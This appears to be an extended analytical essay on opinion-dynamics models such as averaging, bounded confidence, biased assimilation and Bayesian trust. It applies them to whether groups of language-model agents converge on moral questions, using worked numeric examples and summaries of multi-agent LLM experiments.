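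To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that A puts the claim at 30% and B puts it at 60%. Their common knowledge leaves open a range of possibilities. Whatever A might have observed within that range, it would have arrived at 30%, since otherwise its figure would not be common knowledge. A's prior must therefore give the claim a probability of 30% over that range as a whole. By the same reasoning, B's prior must give it 60%. This is impossible, because A and B have the same prior.

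Lehrer's procedure and Aumann's theorem can lead to different answers. Suppose A and B begin at even odds on whether the friend would have abandoned the project on hearing the truth. A's evidence raises A's probability to 80%, and B's independent evidence lowers B's to 10%. If they trust each other equally and average their probabilities, they settle on 45%. If they combine their evidence instead, they get odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%, because B's evidence is stronger.

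That question is factual, and two well-informed agents might have similar priors about it. A common prior is much harder to assume for moral views. Suppose that before considering any evidence, A puts the odds that sparing a friend's feelings can justify false praise at 1 to 4, and B puts them at 4 to 1. Both then hear an argument that triples their odds. A's probability rises to 43% and B's to 92%. They have the same evidence, both have followed Bayes's rule, and each can know exactly what the other thinks, but Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because they started with different priors.

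Much of what people disagree about in morality is which assumptions to start from. Replying that there is only one rational prior about morality, and that A or B doesn't have it, therefore assumes an answer to the question at issue. A moral view also may not always be a probability. A may be certain that honesty and kindness both matter and be undecided only about how to weigh them.

Copies of one language model might come closer to having a common prior, since they share their training, but they are not ideal Bayesian reasoners.

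### A pull toward first opinions

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a version of the averaging model in which agents never entirely let go of their first opinions. Each agent gives a share s of its weight to current opinions, divided as in DeGroot's model, and the remaining 1 − s to the opinion it started with:

xᵢ(t+1) = s × [wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − s) × xᵢ(0).

The first opinion acts as an anchor that keeps pulling the agent back, whatever the others think. A language model could have such an anchor if its first answer stays in its context or its instructions assign it a position. When s is 0.5, half the weight is on first opinions, and A and B stop well short of agreement.

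| Round | A, DeGroot | B, DeGroot | A, with anchor | B, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| End | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

For this pair, the final gap is (1 − s)/(1 − s/2), which is 0.67 when s is 0.5, 0.18 when s is 0.9 and 0.02 when s is 0.99. The gap closes completely only if there is no pull, but a weak pull leaves so little disagreement that an observer might miss it.

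The anchor also makes analyzing A alone much more accurate. Freezing B at 1 gives a value of 0.09 for A, instead of the correct 0.07. Without the anchor, the same shortcut was off by 0.8. How far an analyst can ignore feedback between AIs therefore depends a good deal on whether the AIs have anchors and how strong those anchors are.

### How well averaging describes language models

Yazici and colleagues tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent began for, against or neutral on a topic such as euthanasia, veganism or gene editing, then exchanged messages with its neighbors for 80 rounds. The researchers instructed "self-confident" agents to give their own previous view a weight of 80% and "open-minded" agents 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbors. Another language model scored every message.

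Yazici and colleagues had set the weights themselves, so they could use DeGroot's model to predict where each group would end up. The agents did come to agree, and their final views had an average standard deviation of only 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they often didn't agree on the view the model predicted. When the researchers sorted final views into for, neutral and against, the model predicted the correct category 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only two categories, for and against, it was right 60% of the time.

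The topic affected the outcome more than the agents' first opinions did. In 150 further runs, most agents started on the same side. Groups that began against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favor could still turn against it. On veganism, the agents leaned toward approval.

The model predicted how fast the agents would converge much better than where they would end up. One can calculate from the weights how many rounds disagreement should take to halve (one round for A and B), and the observed times closely matched. This is possible because an influence that shifts every agent equally far in the same direction doesn't change the gaps between them.

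Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) measured such a push in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, using small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then fitted eight equations to some of the discussions and checked how well each predicted the rest. Adding a pull toward one fixed view, the same for every agent in a group, improved the predictions most, reducing the error in the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Adding a pull toward each agent's own first opinion hardly helped, and the weight of that pull never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their starting position.

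A shared pull can produce agreement that has little to do with the discussion. Suppose A and B have no anchor in their first opinions. Each instead gives a weight of 0.2 to the view 0.9 and uses the remaining 0.8 to average as before. Both will end up at 0.9 wherever they started, even if they never exchange a message.

Agents running on different models are drawn toward different views. On gun control, with opinions scored from −1 to 1, the view they were drawn toward was 0.40 for Gemma, 0.64 for Qwen and 0.85 for Llama. Probine and colleagues caution that these figures may reflect the prompts and the scoring method as well as the models' own leanings. If the figures do partly reflect the models, they are another reason not to assume that agents running on different models share a common prior.

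Neither study fits well with the conclusion of He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. They found the opinions of language models "largely consistent" with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except for those of Mistral Large. Their groups of five agents posted short messages for 20 rounds on the question "What kind of person is Noah?" The average fitted value of s ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so the pull toward first opinions was fairly weak in every model.

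Differences in method could explain much of the conflict. Noah is an invented person, chosen so that the models would have no prior knowledge to draw on, so training also gave them little reason to favor one answer. The prompt told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. In addition, He and colleagues estimated the weights from the same discussions that the model was supposed to describe. Fitting weights to a finished discussion is easier than predicting its outcome from weights chosen beforehand, as Yazici and colleagues tried to do. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also keeps every opinion within the range of starting opinions, but *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that opinions in some model families move outside it.

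### Agreement without discussion

The most recent test uses newer models. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) gave ten agents different characters, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric vehicles are practical. The agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds and filled in the same six-item questionnaire after each round. Unlike the other tests, this one included a comparison in which the agents filled in the questionnaire repeatedly without any discussion.

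The Friedkin-Johnsen model best fit three of the six language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A shared pull described Gemini 3.7 Flash better, and a pull toward the extremes described Claude Sonnet 5 better. No equation was clearly best for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a second topic, the four-day work week, Friedkin-Johnsen was best for every model except Gemini. But the best-fitting equation sometimes changed when the researchers doubled the number of agents and rounds, so it may not be a fixed property of a model.

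First opinions seem to matter more here than in the study by Probine and colleagues. The two studies used different models, topics and ways of measuring opinion, and it is hard to tell which of these caused the difference in results.

All six groups disagreed less after discussion than at the start, but the comparison condition, in which agents only filled in the questionnaire, shows that discussion wasn't always the cause. The standard deviation of the agents' views began at 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. With Claude Opus 5, it fell to 0.16 after discussion and to 0.14 without it. With GPT-4.1, it fell to 0.34 after discussion but rose to 0.60 without it. In this setting, GPT-4.1 agents therefore appear to persuade one another more than Opus 5 agents do, though a researcher who saw only the discussions would conclude the opposite.

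Discussion did affect Opus 5 when the agents had more committed characters, such as a climate scientist convinced that subsidies are a moral necessity. Only 60% of agents stayed on their assigned side after discussion, compared with all of them without it, and the standard deviation ended at 0.18 instead of 0.41. Agents in the condition without discussion also didn't write statements, so some of the difference may come from agents responding to their own writing. Isolating the influence of peers would require changing what they say and measuring how far the agent moves.

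### Conventions and moral agreement

Groups of language models can also reach complete agreement when they are rewarded for matching. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could remember only its last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

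With all four language models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. This happened by the fifteenth round for three of the models, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Each agent was only trying to match its current partner, not to establish a common letter for the group.

Some letters won more often than others, even where individual agents had shown no preference. When agents running Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither significantly different from an even split. In their third, they picked M 56.3% of the time. From then on, agents saw M more often in successful interactions, which made them still more likely to choose it.

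The imbalance came from how agents responded to particular histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, but an agent with the same history with the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing the model with an empty memory would miss this. Testing one agent with the right memories could reveal it, but the tester would first have to know which memories interaction in the group tends to produce. Here, the usual practice of studying agents one at a time gives the wrong forecast for the group.

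In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the rival letter. To overturn an established choice, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the language model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without them. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, a single agent that never changes its view eventually brings everyone else to that view if they all listen to it, even indirectly.

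The naming game doesn't show that AIs will agree about morality in the same way. In the game, the reason to choose M is that others choose it, and Q would be just as good if everyone switched to it. But if every agent came to approve of the kind lie, the friend would still spend more months on a project that will probably fail. B's approval might be evidence that A has overlooked something, but it doesn't make the lie permissible in the way that B's choice of M makes M the winning letter.

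The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, and Ashery and colleagues list moral judgments among the things conventions can cover. Suppose a guest says "I love it" about a present they dislike. Whether this deceives anyone depends partly on how people usually understand such remarks. In a community where everyone hears "I love it" as a thank-you, the guest misleads nobody. A convention can therefore change which acts count as deceptive, but it doesn't settle whether deceiving a friend to spare their feelings is wrong.

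Agents that work together may also need a common policy even if they disagree about what is right. If A and B jointly give feedback on people's creative work, they have to decide how much to praise it, and an inconsistent policy might be worse than either agent's preferred one. They could settle on a policy while A still thinks false praise is wrong and B still thinks it is kind. Researchers who recorded only their feedback would count this as moral agreement.

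## The view that discussion leaves agents divided

In DeGroot's averaging model, A gives B's opinion the same weight however outlandish A finds it. Real listeners are choosier. An agent that thinks the lie about the project was wrong may take seriously someone who finds it excusable and ignore someone who finds it noble. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, studied a model in which every agent has a tolerance, written ε, and considers only opinions within that distance of its own. Its next opinion is their plain average:

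xᵢ(t+1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε.

Each agent averages its own opinion with the others that are close enough to it. As opinions move, agents become close enough to influence each other or stop being so. The influence weights therefore change, and DeGroot's guarantee of agreement, which assumes constant weights, no longer applies.

Take five agents whose views of the kind lie are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, where 1 again means clearly fine.

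| Round | Tolerance 0.25 | Tolerance 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 1 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 1 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.35, 0.73, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.37, 0.66, 0.82 |
| 3 | no change | 0.38, 0.38, 0.47, 0.47, 0.62 |
| 4 | no change | 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 |

With a tolerance of 0.25, the agents at 0.4 and 0.8 are too far apart to influence each other, so the lower three settle on 0.2 and the upper two on 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.45, those two agents influence each other and their neighbors move with them, until all five are within tolerance of one another and agree on about 0.46.

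That agreement depends on the agent at 0.4. Without that agent, the other four would end up at 0.1 and 0.9 even with the larger tolerance. So the strictest agent ends up undecided about the lie if this one moderate takes part, and firmly against it otherwise.

### How groups form and why they last

Once the gap between two neighboring opinions exceeds the tolerance, it never closes, because agents below the gap don't average with agents above it. An average of the lower group's opinions can't exceed the highest of them, so the lower group can't move up into the gap. Likewise, the upper group can't move down into it.

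A group can also split when it starts with no such gap. Hegselmann and Krause report that up to four agents always agree if each starts within tolerance of the next, but that five may not, and that six evenly spaced agents fail to agree if the spacing equals the tolerance. For example, six agents with a tolerance of 0.2 might start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The agents at the ends have neighbors on only one side, so they move inward, closer to the next agents. By the fifth round, these outer pairs have pulled the two middle agents apart, to 0.38 and 0.62. That gap exceeds the tolerance, so the two halves stop influencing each other and settle at 0.33 and 0.67.

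In simulations of 625 agents with random starting opinions, Hegselmann and Krause found that 38 distinct opinions remained at a tolerance of 0.01, two at 0.15 and one at 0.25. These were single runs, but 50 repetitions at each of 40 tolerances showed the same progression. They also simulated agents that consider more distant opinions in one direction than in the other. If agents consider much more permissive views but only slightly stricter ones, any agreement they reach moves toward the permissive end.

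The one-agent assumption still fails when discussion leaves agents divided. With a tolerance of 0.25, the agent at 0 moves to 0.2 because of the two agents near it. But the lower three would end up at 0.2 as long as the upper two stayed above 0.65. An analyst could therefore study one group at a time, after locating the gaps between groups.

### Division without polarization

Hegselmann and Krause call it "polarisation" when two camps survive, but the camps need not have moved apart. In the five-agent example, the lower three agents average 0.2 and the upper two average 0.9, both at the start and at the end. With six evenly spaced agents, the lower and upper halves start with averages of 0.2 and 0.8 and end up closer together. Limited tolerance makes agents ignore distant views, but it never moves anyone outside the starting range.

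In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) prove a related result about DeGroot's model. For each pair of agents that influence each other, they multiply the squared difference between the agents' opinions by the strength of the link, then add up the results to measure disagreement. When links are equally strong in both directions, repeated averaging never raises this total, even if agents talk almost entirely to those who already agree with them. They acknowledge that a measure covering all pairs, linked or not, can rise for some choices of weights. But when averaging leads to consensus, no measure of disagreement can end up higher than it began.

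Mixing mostly with like-minded agents is therefore not enough to explain polarization. Something has to make agents more extreme than they were.

### Reading mixed evidence in one's own favor

Dandekar and colleagues take their explanation from an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. People with opposing views saw the same inconclusive evidence and became more extreme. They accepted whatever supported their side and looked for flaws in the rest, a habit psychologists call biased assimilation.

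Suppose an agent with opinion x reads a fixed body of arguments, of which a share s supports the view that the lie was fine. Its next opinion is

x(t+1) = [w·x + xᵇ·s] / [w + xᵇ·s + (1 − x)ᵇ·(1 − s)],

where x on the right is the current opinion, w is the weight the agent gives it, and b measures bias. The factor xᵇ makes supporting arguments count for more the more the agent already agrees with them, and (1 − x)ᵇ does the same for opposing arguments. If b is 0, both factors equal 1 and the formula is ordinary averaging.

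Suppose A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.8, w is 1, and both read the same evenly balanced arguments. With b = 0, they move to 0.35 and 0.65. With b = 1, they don't move. With b = 2, they move to 0.16 and 0.84, and they approach 0 and 1 if they keep reading.

Better evidence doesn't necessarily correct this. When b is 2, the tipping point is 1 − s, so if 70% of the arguments favor the lie, an agent that starts above 0.3 becomes certain that the lie was fine. Agent A starts at 0.2, so it becomes certain that the lie was wrong.

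If two agents are further apart after a discussion than before it, the arguments they read may have caused this, rather than anything either did in response to the other. In that case, they could have diverged without ever meeting, and an analyst who knew the arguments and each agent's bias could predict separately where each would end up.

Biased agents that do influence each other can reach any of three outcomes. Dandekar and colleagues consider two equally large groups, one starting at some opinion above 0.5 and the other equally far below it. Links within a group are h times as likely as links between groups. If the agents' bias, b, is at least 1, the groups move to opposite extremes, even if links favor members of the same group only slightly. If b is below 2/(h + 1), the groups agree on 0.5. For values of b in between, they settle at two different opinions that don't depend on how far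 apart they began.

With h = 3 and b = 0.6, for instance, those positions are 0.12 and 0.88. Groups that start at 0.3 and 0.7 polarize, while groups that start at 0.05 and 0.95 move closer together. So the same agents, talking in the same way, can look like evidence for or against polarization, depending on their initial opinions.

### Moving away from opponents

An agent may also reject a view because of who holds it. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes models that add this backfire effect to biased assimilation, and models that include hostile as well as friendly links between agents.

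*Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2013) shows how distrust can drive apart two agents that start out agreeing. It uses a simulation program called Laputa, in which each agent assigns a probability to one claim, hears arguments for and against it, and estimates how reliable each source is. If agent A thinks agent B is right with probability ρ, an argument from B in favor of the claim multiplies A's odds by ρ/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below 0.5, this factor is below 1, so A treats B's argument for the claim as evidence against it.

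Say A and B each think it 60% likely that the lie was permissible, and each estimates the other's reliability at 0.38, so each treats the other's arguments as evidence for the opposite conclusion. An agent argues for the claim when its probability is at least 58% and against it when its probability is at most 42%. If A happens to speak twice before B does, B's probability falls to 48% and then to 36%. B now argues that the lie was wrong, which raises A's probability to 71%. A argues for the lie again, and B's probability drops to 26%.

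This calculation holds trust fixed, but in Vallinder and Olsson's simulation, each agent trusts the other less and less because it keeps hearing the opposite of what it believes. The two end up certain of opposite conclusions.

This effect occurs only if A thinks that B is wrong more often than right. If A considers B no better than a coin toss, ρ is 0.5 and B's arguments leave A's opinion unchanged. A also has to treat B's argument only as a signal about the claim. If A could check for itself whether the friend would waste months on the project, its opinion of B would matter much less. Both conditions are demanding, and groups of language models have so far not polarized unless researchers prompted them to.

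### When a moral outlook is many linked beliefs

All these models reduce a moral outlook to one number. *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III* (Riegler and Douven, 2009) gives agents whole theories instead. A theory is a list of which combinations of claims could be true, and the distance between two theories is the number of combinations on which they differ.

There are four combinations of verdicts on the two lies: both were wrong, only the lie about the project was, only the guest's lie was, or neither was. Suppose agent A thinks both were wrong, B thinks neither was, and C thinks only the lie about the project was. A and B differ on two combinations, because each accepts one that the other rules out. A and C also differ on two, for the same reason. On this measure, C is no closer to A than B is, even though C agrees with A about the project and B agrees with A about neither lie.

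Agents in this model compromise by voting. An agent keeps any combination that wins a majority of the votes, which come from the agents it listens to, itself included, and from the evidence, which counts for some votes too. If A, B and C listen to one another and there is no evidence, no combination gets more than one vote out of three, so all four combinations lose. That would leave each agent with a theory on which nothing could be true, so the model gives each one a new theory at random. Unlike numbers, which can always be averaged, two or three moral theories may have no sensible compromise.

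In Riegler and Douven's simulations, 100 agents moved around a grid, each with a theory about four claims, which can be true or false in 16 combinations. The agents received evidence about which theory was true. When they listened only to agents whose theories differed from their own on at most three combinations, they hardly converged on the truth. When the limit was six, they converged strongly. As in the simpler model, a fairly small change in the limit made a large difference.

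Links between beliefs can also spread agreement. In *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016) modeled how people influence each other when some of their beliefs depend logically on others. For example, they modeled how Americans' changing views on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction changed their views on whether the invasion was justified. Similarly, if A and B disagree about the kind lie only because they disagree about whether the friend will quit, settling whether the friend will quit could lead them to agree about the lie.

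*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* models agents that adjust linked beliefs without influencing one another, while DeGroot's model covers social influence on a single belief. *Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Belief System Dynamics under Logic Constraints* (2018) argues for including both social influence and links between beliefs, since deduction from principles alone can't explain how opinions form. Other agents may then affect where an agent ends up on a belief it never discusses, by changing its view on a connected one.

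### Disagreeing about how much a reason proves

A shared fact doesn't help much if agents disagree about its significance. Suppose A and B each start at even odds that the lie was permissible, then hear pairs of considerations, one about honesty and one about kindness. Both agree that honesty counts against the lie and kindness for it. But for each consideration about honesty, A divides its odds by 3 and B divides by 2. For each one about kindness, A multiplies its odds by 2 and B multiplies by 3.

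After one pair, A is at 40% and B at 60%. After two pairs they are at 31% and 69%, and after five at 12% and 88%. Both have heard the same considerations and updated on all of them by Bayes's rule, and more shared considerations would move them further apart.

They could avoid this by discussing how to weigh honesty and kindness. If both adopted a factor of 2.5 for each and then reconsidered everything they had heard, the considerations would cancel and both would return to 50%. But suppose each agent discusses these weights only with agents whose probability is within 30 points of its own. The two would be 20 points apart after one pair of considerations and would still talk, but after a second pair they would be 38 points apart and would not. They would therefore reach agreement only if they compared their weights before the second pair.

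The same danger appears in simulations of scientific communities. The simulated scientists share all their data but disagree about how strongly it supports a hypothesis, and they discuss this only with colleagues whose views are close enough to theirs. At some levels of tolerance for disagreement, larger batches of data make agreement less likely, because the scientists' views move apart before they can correct one another.

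The comparison with ethics is imperfect. In these simulations there is a correct way to read the data, and the scientists' first guesses scatter around it, so discussing their differences tends to help. In ethics, nobody can assume that the average agent gives honesty roughly the right weight. A and B might settle on equal weights and both be wrong. Moral philosophers also dispute whether a right weight exists.

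### Whether moral truth would reunite the groups

Someone who believes in moral truth can object that these models mostly leave out what the agents are reflecting on. If the lie really was wrong, agents who reflect carefully should tend to see that it was, even if they never listen to the other side.

Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added such a tendency to their model. Let T be the true answer, αᵢ the strength of agent i's pull toward it, and fᵢ the average of the opinions within the agent's tolerance. Then

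xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢT + (1 − αᵢ)fᵢ(x(t)).

The agents don't see T directly. The pull stands for whatever makes their thinking tend toward the right answer, such as good arguments or careful attention to cases.

Suppose the truth is 0.6 in the example of the two groups stuck at 0.2 and 0.9 with a tolerance of 0.25. If α is 0.1 for everyone, each group moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.6 in every round, so the gap between them also shrinks by a tenth. After ten rounds the gap is 0.24, which is within the tolerance again, and the groups merge. If α is 0.01, this takes 103 rounds. Hegselmann and Krause prove that, under rather weak conditions on how agents influence one another, if everyone is pulled toward the truth, however slightly, they all come to agree on it.

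They also prove that one truth-seeking agent can sometimes be enough to lead everyone else to the truth, but this depends on the conditions. Suppose only the upper group is drawn toward the truth. If the truth is 0.6, the upper group stops there, too far away to influence the lower group, which stays at 0.2. If the truth is 0.4, the upper group gets close enough on its way down to influence the lower group and bring it to the truth too.

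### From lasting disagreement to doubt about moral facts

If moral truth would lead people to agree, lasting disagreement might be evidence that it doesn't exist or doesn't affect anyone. This is the Argument from Disagreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces to antiquity. Its best-known modern defender, J. L. Mackie, held that differences in moral codes are easier to explain by different ways of life than by distorted perceptions of objective values.

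The argument also assumes that moral truth can be discovered, because a truth that nobody could discover would produce no agreement. Most philosophers who believe in moral truth think people can discover at least some of it. They attribute existing disagreement to self-interest, prejudice, too little reflection, and disputes about ordinary facts, such as the effects of the death penalty.

Gustafsson and Peterson (2010), in *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement*, tested whether moral facts would produce agreement despite such disturbances. They simulated 50 people for 1,000 rounds, with a tolerance of 0.1. Each person's previous view had a weight of 200, and the average view of like-minded people had a weight of 1. Five authorities, comparable to a church or an influential book, appeared for 10 to 30 rounds each, with a weight of 3 for anyone within their reach. Five sudden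 shifts changed the views of part of the population, and every 30 to 70 rounds a successor with a randomly altered view replaced each person.

Without moral facts, disagreement persisted for all 1,000 rounds. With a moral fact as influential as a single authority, people soon reached consensus. They also reached it, though more slowly, when the fact had a third of that influence, and they reached it even when there were 50 authorities instead of five. Gustafsson and Peterson then did 10,000 more runs with moral facts, varying most settings at random by up to half, and the results stayed much the same. They conclude that, since people still disagree about abortion, moral facts about it probably either don't exist or have no significant influence on opinion.

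That conclusion depends on how long a round lasts. In the version with the weaker moral fact, someone whom no authority influences moves 1/202 of the way to the truth in each round, so the distance halves about every 140 rounds. Gustafsson and Peterson suggest that a round could be a month, in which case halving the distance would take about 12 years. But they also allow rounds as long as a year, and a century of debate would then close only about 40% of the distance. In that case, a century of disagreement about abortion would be only weak evidence against a weak influence from moral facts.

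Disagreement also persists if some authorities are permanent. When Gustafsson and Peterson simulated one permanent authority opposed to the truth, at most two opinions remained in the population. With seven strong permanent authorities, many opinions survived, but hardly anyone changed their mind after an early period. They reject both results as unrealistic because people hold many intermediate views on moral questions and sometimes change them. With seven weaker authorities and more random change, the results looked plausible at first, but after a few hundred rounds no one held opinions in some parts of the range. They grant that, under some assumptions, disagreement can last even if moral facts influence people's opinions.

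They also consider the objection that the argument proves too much, since people disagree about whether there is life in other galaxies, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact of the matter. They reply that the simulation shows only that the facts haven't yet influenced opinion. By the same reasoning, moral facts might influence opinion later, if people found better methods. The argument therefore can't show whether AIs that reflected in some new way would also remain divided.

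### A reply from a different simulation

Vallinder and Olsson accept these results but not what Gustafsson and Peterson infer from them. In Laputa, agents consider a yes-or-no claim, such as that abortion is permissible. They can each consult their own moral judgment, which is right with some fixed probability, and exchange arguments with others. They also keep revising how much they trust each source, including their own judgment.

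When moral judgment was right only half the time, and so carried no information about the truth, the average over 100,000 simulated societies was an even split. When it was right three times out of four, a majority accepted the truth, but a substantial minority still ended up believing the opposite, which Vallinder and Olsson describe as something like a 70–30 split. They suspect that most deep moral conflicts look more like 70–30 than 50–50, and point out that most nations have rejected capital punishment. If they are right, lasting disagreement might even be a sign that moral truth influences opinion.

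The rules for revising trust suggest one way for agents with fairly good judgment to go wrong. Suppose early mistakes and misleading arguments convince an agent of a falsehood. When its own judgment then gives the right answer, the agent is surprised and trusts its judgment less. If that trust falls below one half, the agent treats each further right answer as support for the falsehood.

An even split doesn't rule out moral truth either. Laputa also produces an even split if agents have good judgment but believe each other to be systematic liars, or if they trust half the population and distrust the other half. The second case resembles real moral disputes, in which people often trust their own side. But if agents also talk more to their own side, the split becomes 70–30 or 80–20.

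The inference from a 70–30 split to moral truth is weaker than it looks, because the figure is an average over many societies. It could arise if every society split 70–30, but also if 70% of societies agreed completely on the truth and the other 30% on the falsehood. Vallinder and Olsson make the same point about the even split, warning that it doesn't mean every society is divided. To learn from a single society's 70–30 split, we would need to know how often such splits occur if there is moral truth and how often they occur if there isn't. Their reply better supports the claim that the earlier result depends on the choice of model.

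They also prefer Laputa because it uses Bayes's rule and bases trust on a source's record. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, they argue, it is unclear why an agent should ignore someone merely for holding a distant view. However, that model places views on a scale, so an agent can think the kind lie was somewhat wrong, which Laputa's yes-or-no claims do not allow.

### Which assumptions decide the result

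The models differ mainly in whether small pulls toward the truth accumulate. In Hegselmann and Krause's equation they always do, because every round removes part of the remaining distance to the truth and an agent's beliefs cannot weaken the pull. In Laputa, an agent that becomes convinced of a falsehood can lose trust in the judgment that would have corrected it.

In Riegler and Douven's model, evidence with few votes may have no effect. If everyone an agent listens to has ruled out the same combination of claims, and evidence has fewer votes than those agents combined, that combination can never win a majority, however often the evidence supports it. In most of their simulations, evidence had only a tenth as many votes as those agents, so a group that agreed on a false theory would keep it forever unless it met agents who thought differently.

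Whether misleading influences last matters just as much. Suppose two groups are pulled equally strongly toward the truth, at 0.6, and toward their own anchors, at 0.1 for one group and 0.9 for the other. They settle halfway between the truth and their anchors, at 0.35 and 0.75. That gap of 0.4 exceeds a tolerance of 0.25, so they stay divided no matter how much time passes. Gustafsson and Peterson's temporary authorities don't have this effect, because each disappears while the pull toward the truth continues. Two groups of agents running on models with different leanings could therefore stay divided even if moral truth influenced both.

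Agents with the same leaning can instead come to agree on a mistaken view. In Hegselmann and Krause's equation, T, the value that pulls agents' opinions toward it, does not have to be true. A mistaken leaning shared by every copy of a model would therefore reunite divided groups of copies just as the truth would.

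## The view that discussion leads where nobody started

Agents that only average one another's views can never move outside the range of views they started with. Let m be the lowest view in the group and M the highest. Each agent's next view is a weighted average of the current ones, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If every view in that average were M, the result would be M. No view is higher than M, so the actual result can't be higher either, and by the same reasoning it can't be lower than m. All views therefore still lie between m and M after one round, and the same argument applies to every later round.

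The result holds even if the weights change from round to round, so it covers agents that ignore distant views. It also covers agents that keep returning to their first opinions, because those opinions lie within the range.

The limit is tighter when a view has several parts. Suppose A gives honesty an importance of 0.9 and kindness 0.1, while B does the reverse. In any average of these two views, the numbers for honesty and kindness add up to 1. Averaging can bring A and B to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0.7 and 0.3, but not to 0.9 for both. If discussion convinces them to give both values 0.9, they have left their starting range, even though one of them already gave each value that number.

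If a group ends up outside its starting range, something other than averaging must have moved it. Something else can also move a group that stays inside the range. If A and B start at 0.2 and 0.8 and give each other equal weight, averaging would bring them both to 0.5, so it doesn't explain why they end up at 0.75.

### When leaving the range is reasonable

Agents can have good reason to end up more confident than any of them was at the start. Suppose A and B begin at even odds on whether the lie about the friend's project was permissible. Each then thinks of a different consideration in the lie's favor, which multiplies that agent's odds by 1.5 and raises its confidence to 60%. After they share these considerations, each should multiply its odds by 1.5 again, to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Five agents with five such considerations should end up at 88%, whereas averaging their separate estimates would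 leave them all at 60%.

New reasons account for this movement, so it isn't drift. But it depends on A and B having thought of different considerations. If both thought of the same one, neither can add to the other's view, and both should stay at 60%. Two copies of one language model will often think of the same consideration, and if their confidence still rises when they find they agree, they are counting it twice.

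### A pull from outside the discussion

A group can also leave its starting range because each agent has a fixed view that it keeps moving toward. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, the computer scientists Apurba Pokharel and Ram Dantu give each agent i an anchor bᵢ, which can lie anywhere on the scale:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α × [the sum of xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t) over every agent j that i reads] + βᵢ × [bᵢ − xᵢ(t)].

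Here α is how strongly the other agents pull on an agent's opinion, and βᵢ is how strongly the anchor does. The model reduces to DeGroot's if βᵢ is 0, and to Friedkin and Johnsen's if the anchor is the agent's first opinion. The anchor is "hidden" because the agent never has to state it. Researchers infer it from how the agent's opinions change.

Suppose A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.4, so both lean toward condemning the lie. Both have an anchor at 0.8, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. In the first round, A moves up 0.06 toward B and another 0.06 toward its anchor. B moves down 0.06 toward A and up 0.04 toward its anchor.

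| Round | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.380 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 0.404 | 0.395 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.438 | 0.436 |
| 10 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| End | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

B leaves the starting range in the second round, and the average passes 0.4 in the third. In the end, both agents firmly approve of a lie that neither approved of at first.

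As with the shared pull described earlier, the discussion has no effect on where A and B end up. They move toward each other by equal amounts, so these moves cancel out in the average. Only the anchor changes the average, closing a tenth of the remaining distance in each round, so after t rounds the average is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ. An analyst who left B out would get A's endpoint right, while one who froze B at its first answer would put A's endpoint at 0.5. So a group that leaves its starting range may still consist of agents that can be analyzed one at a time.

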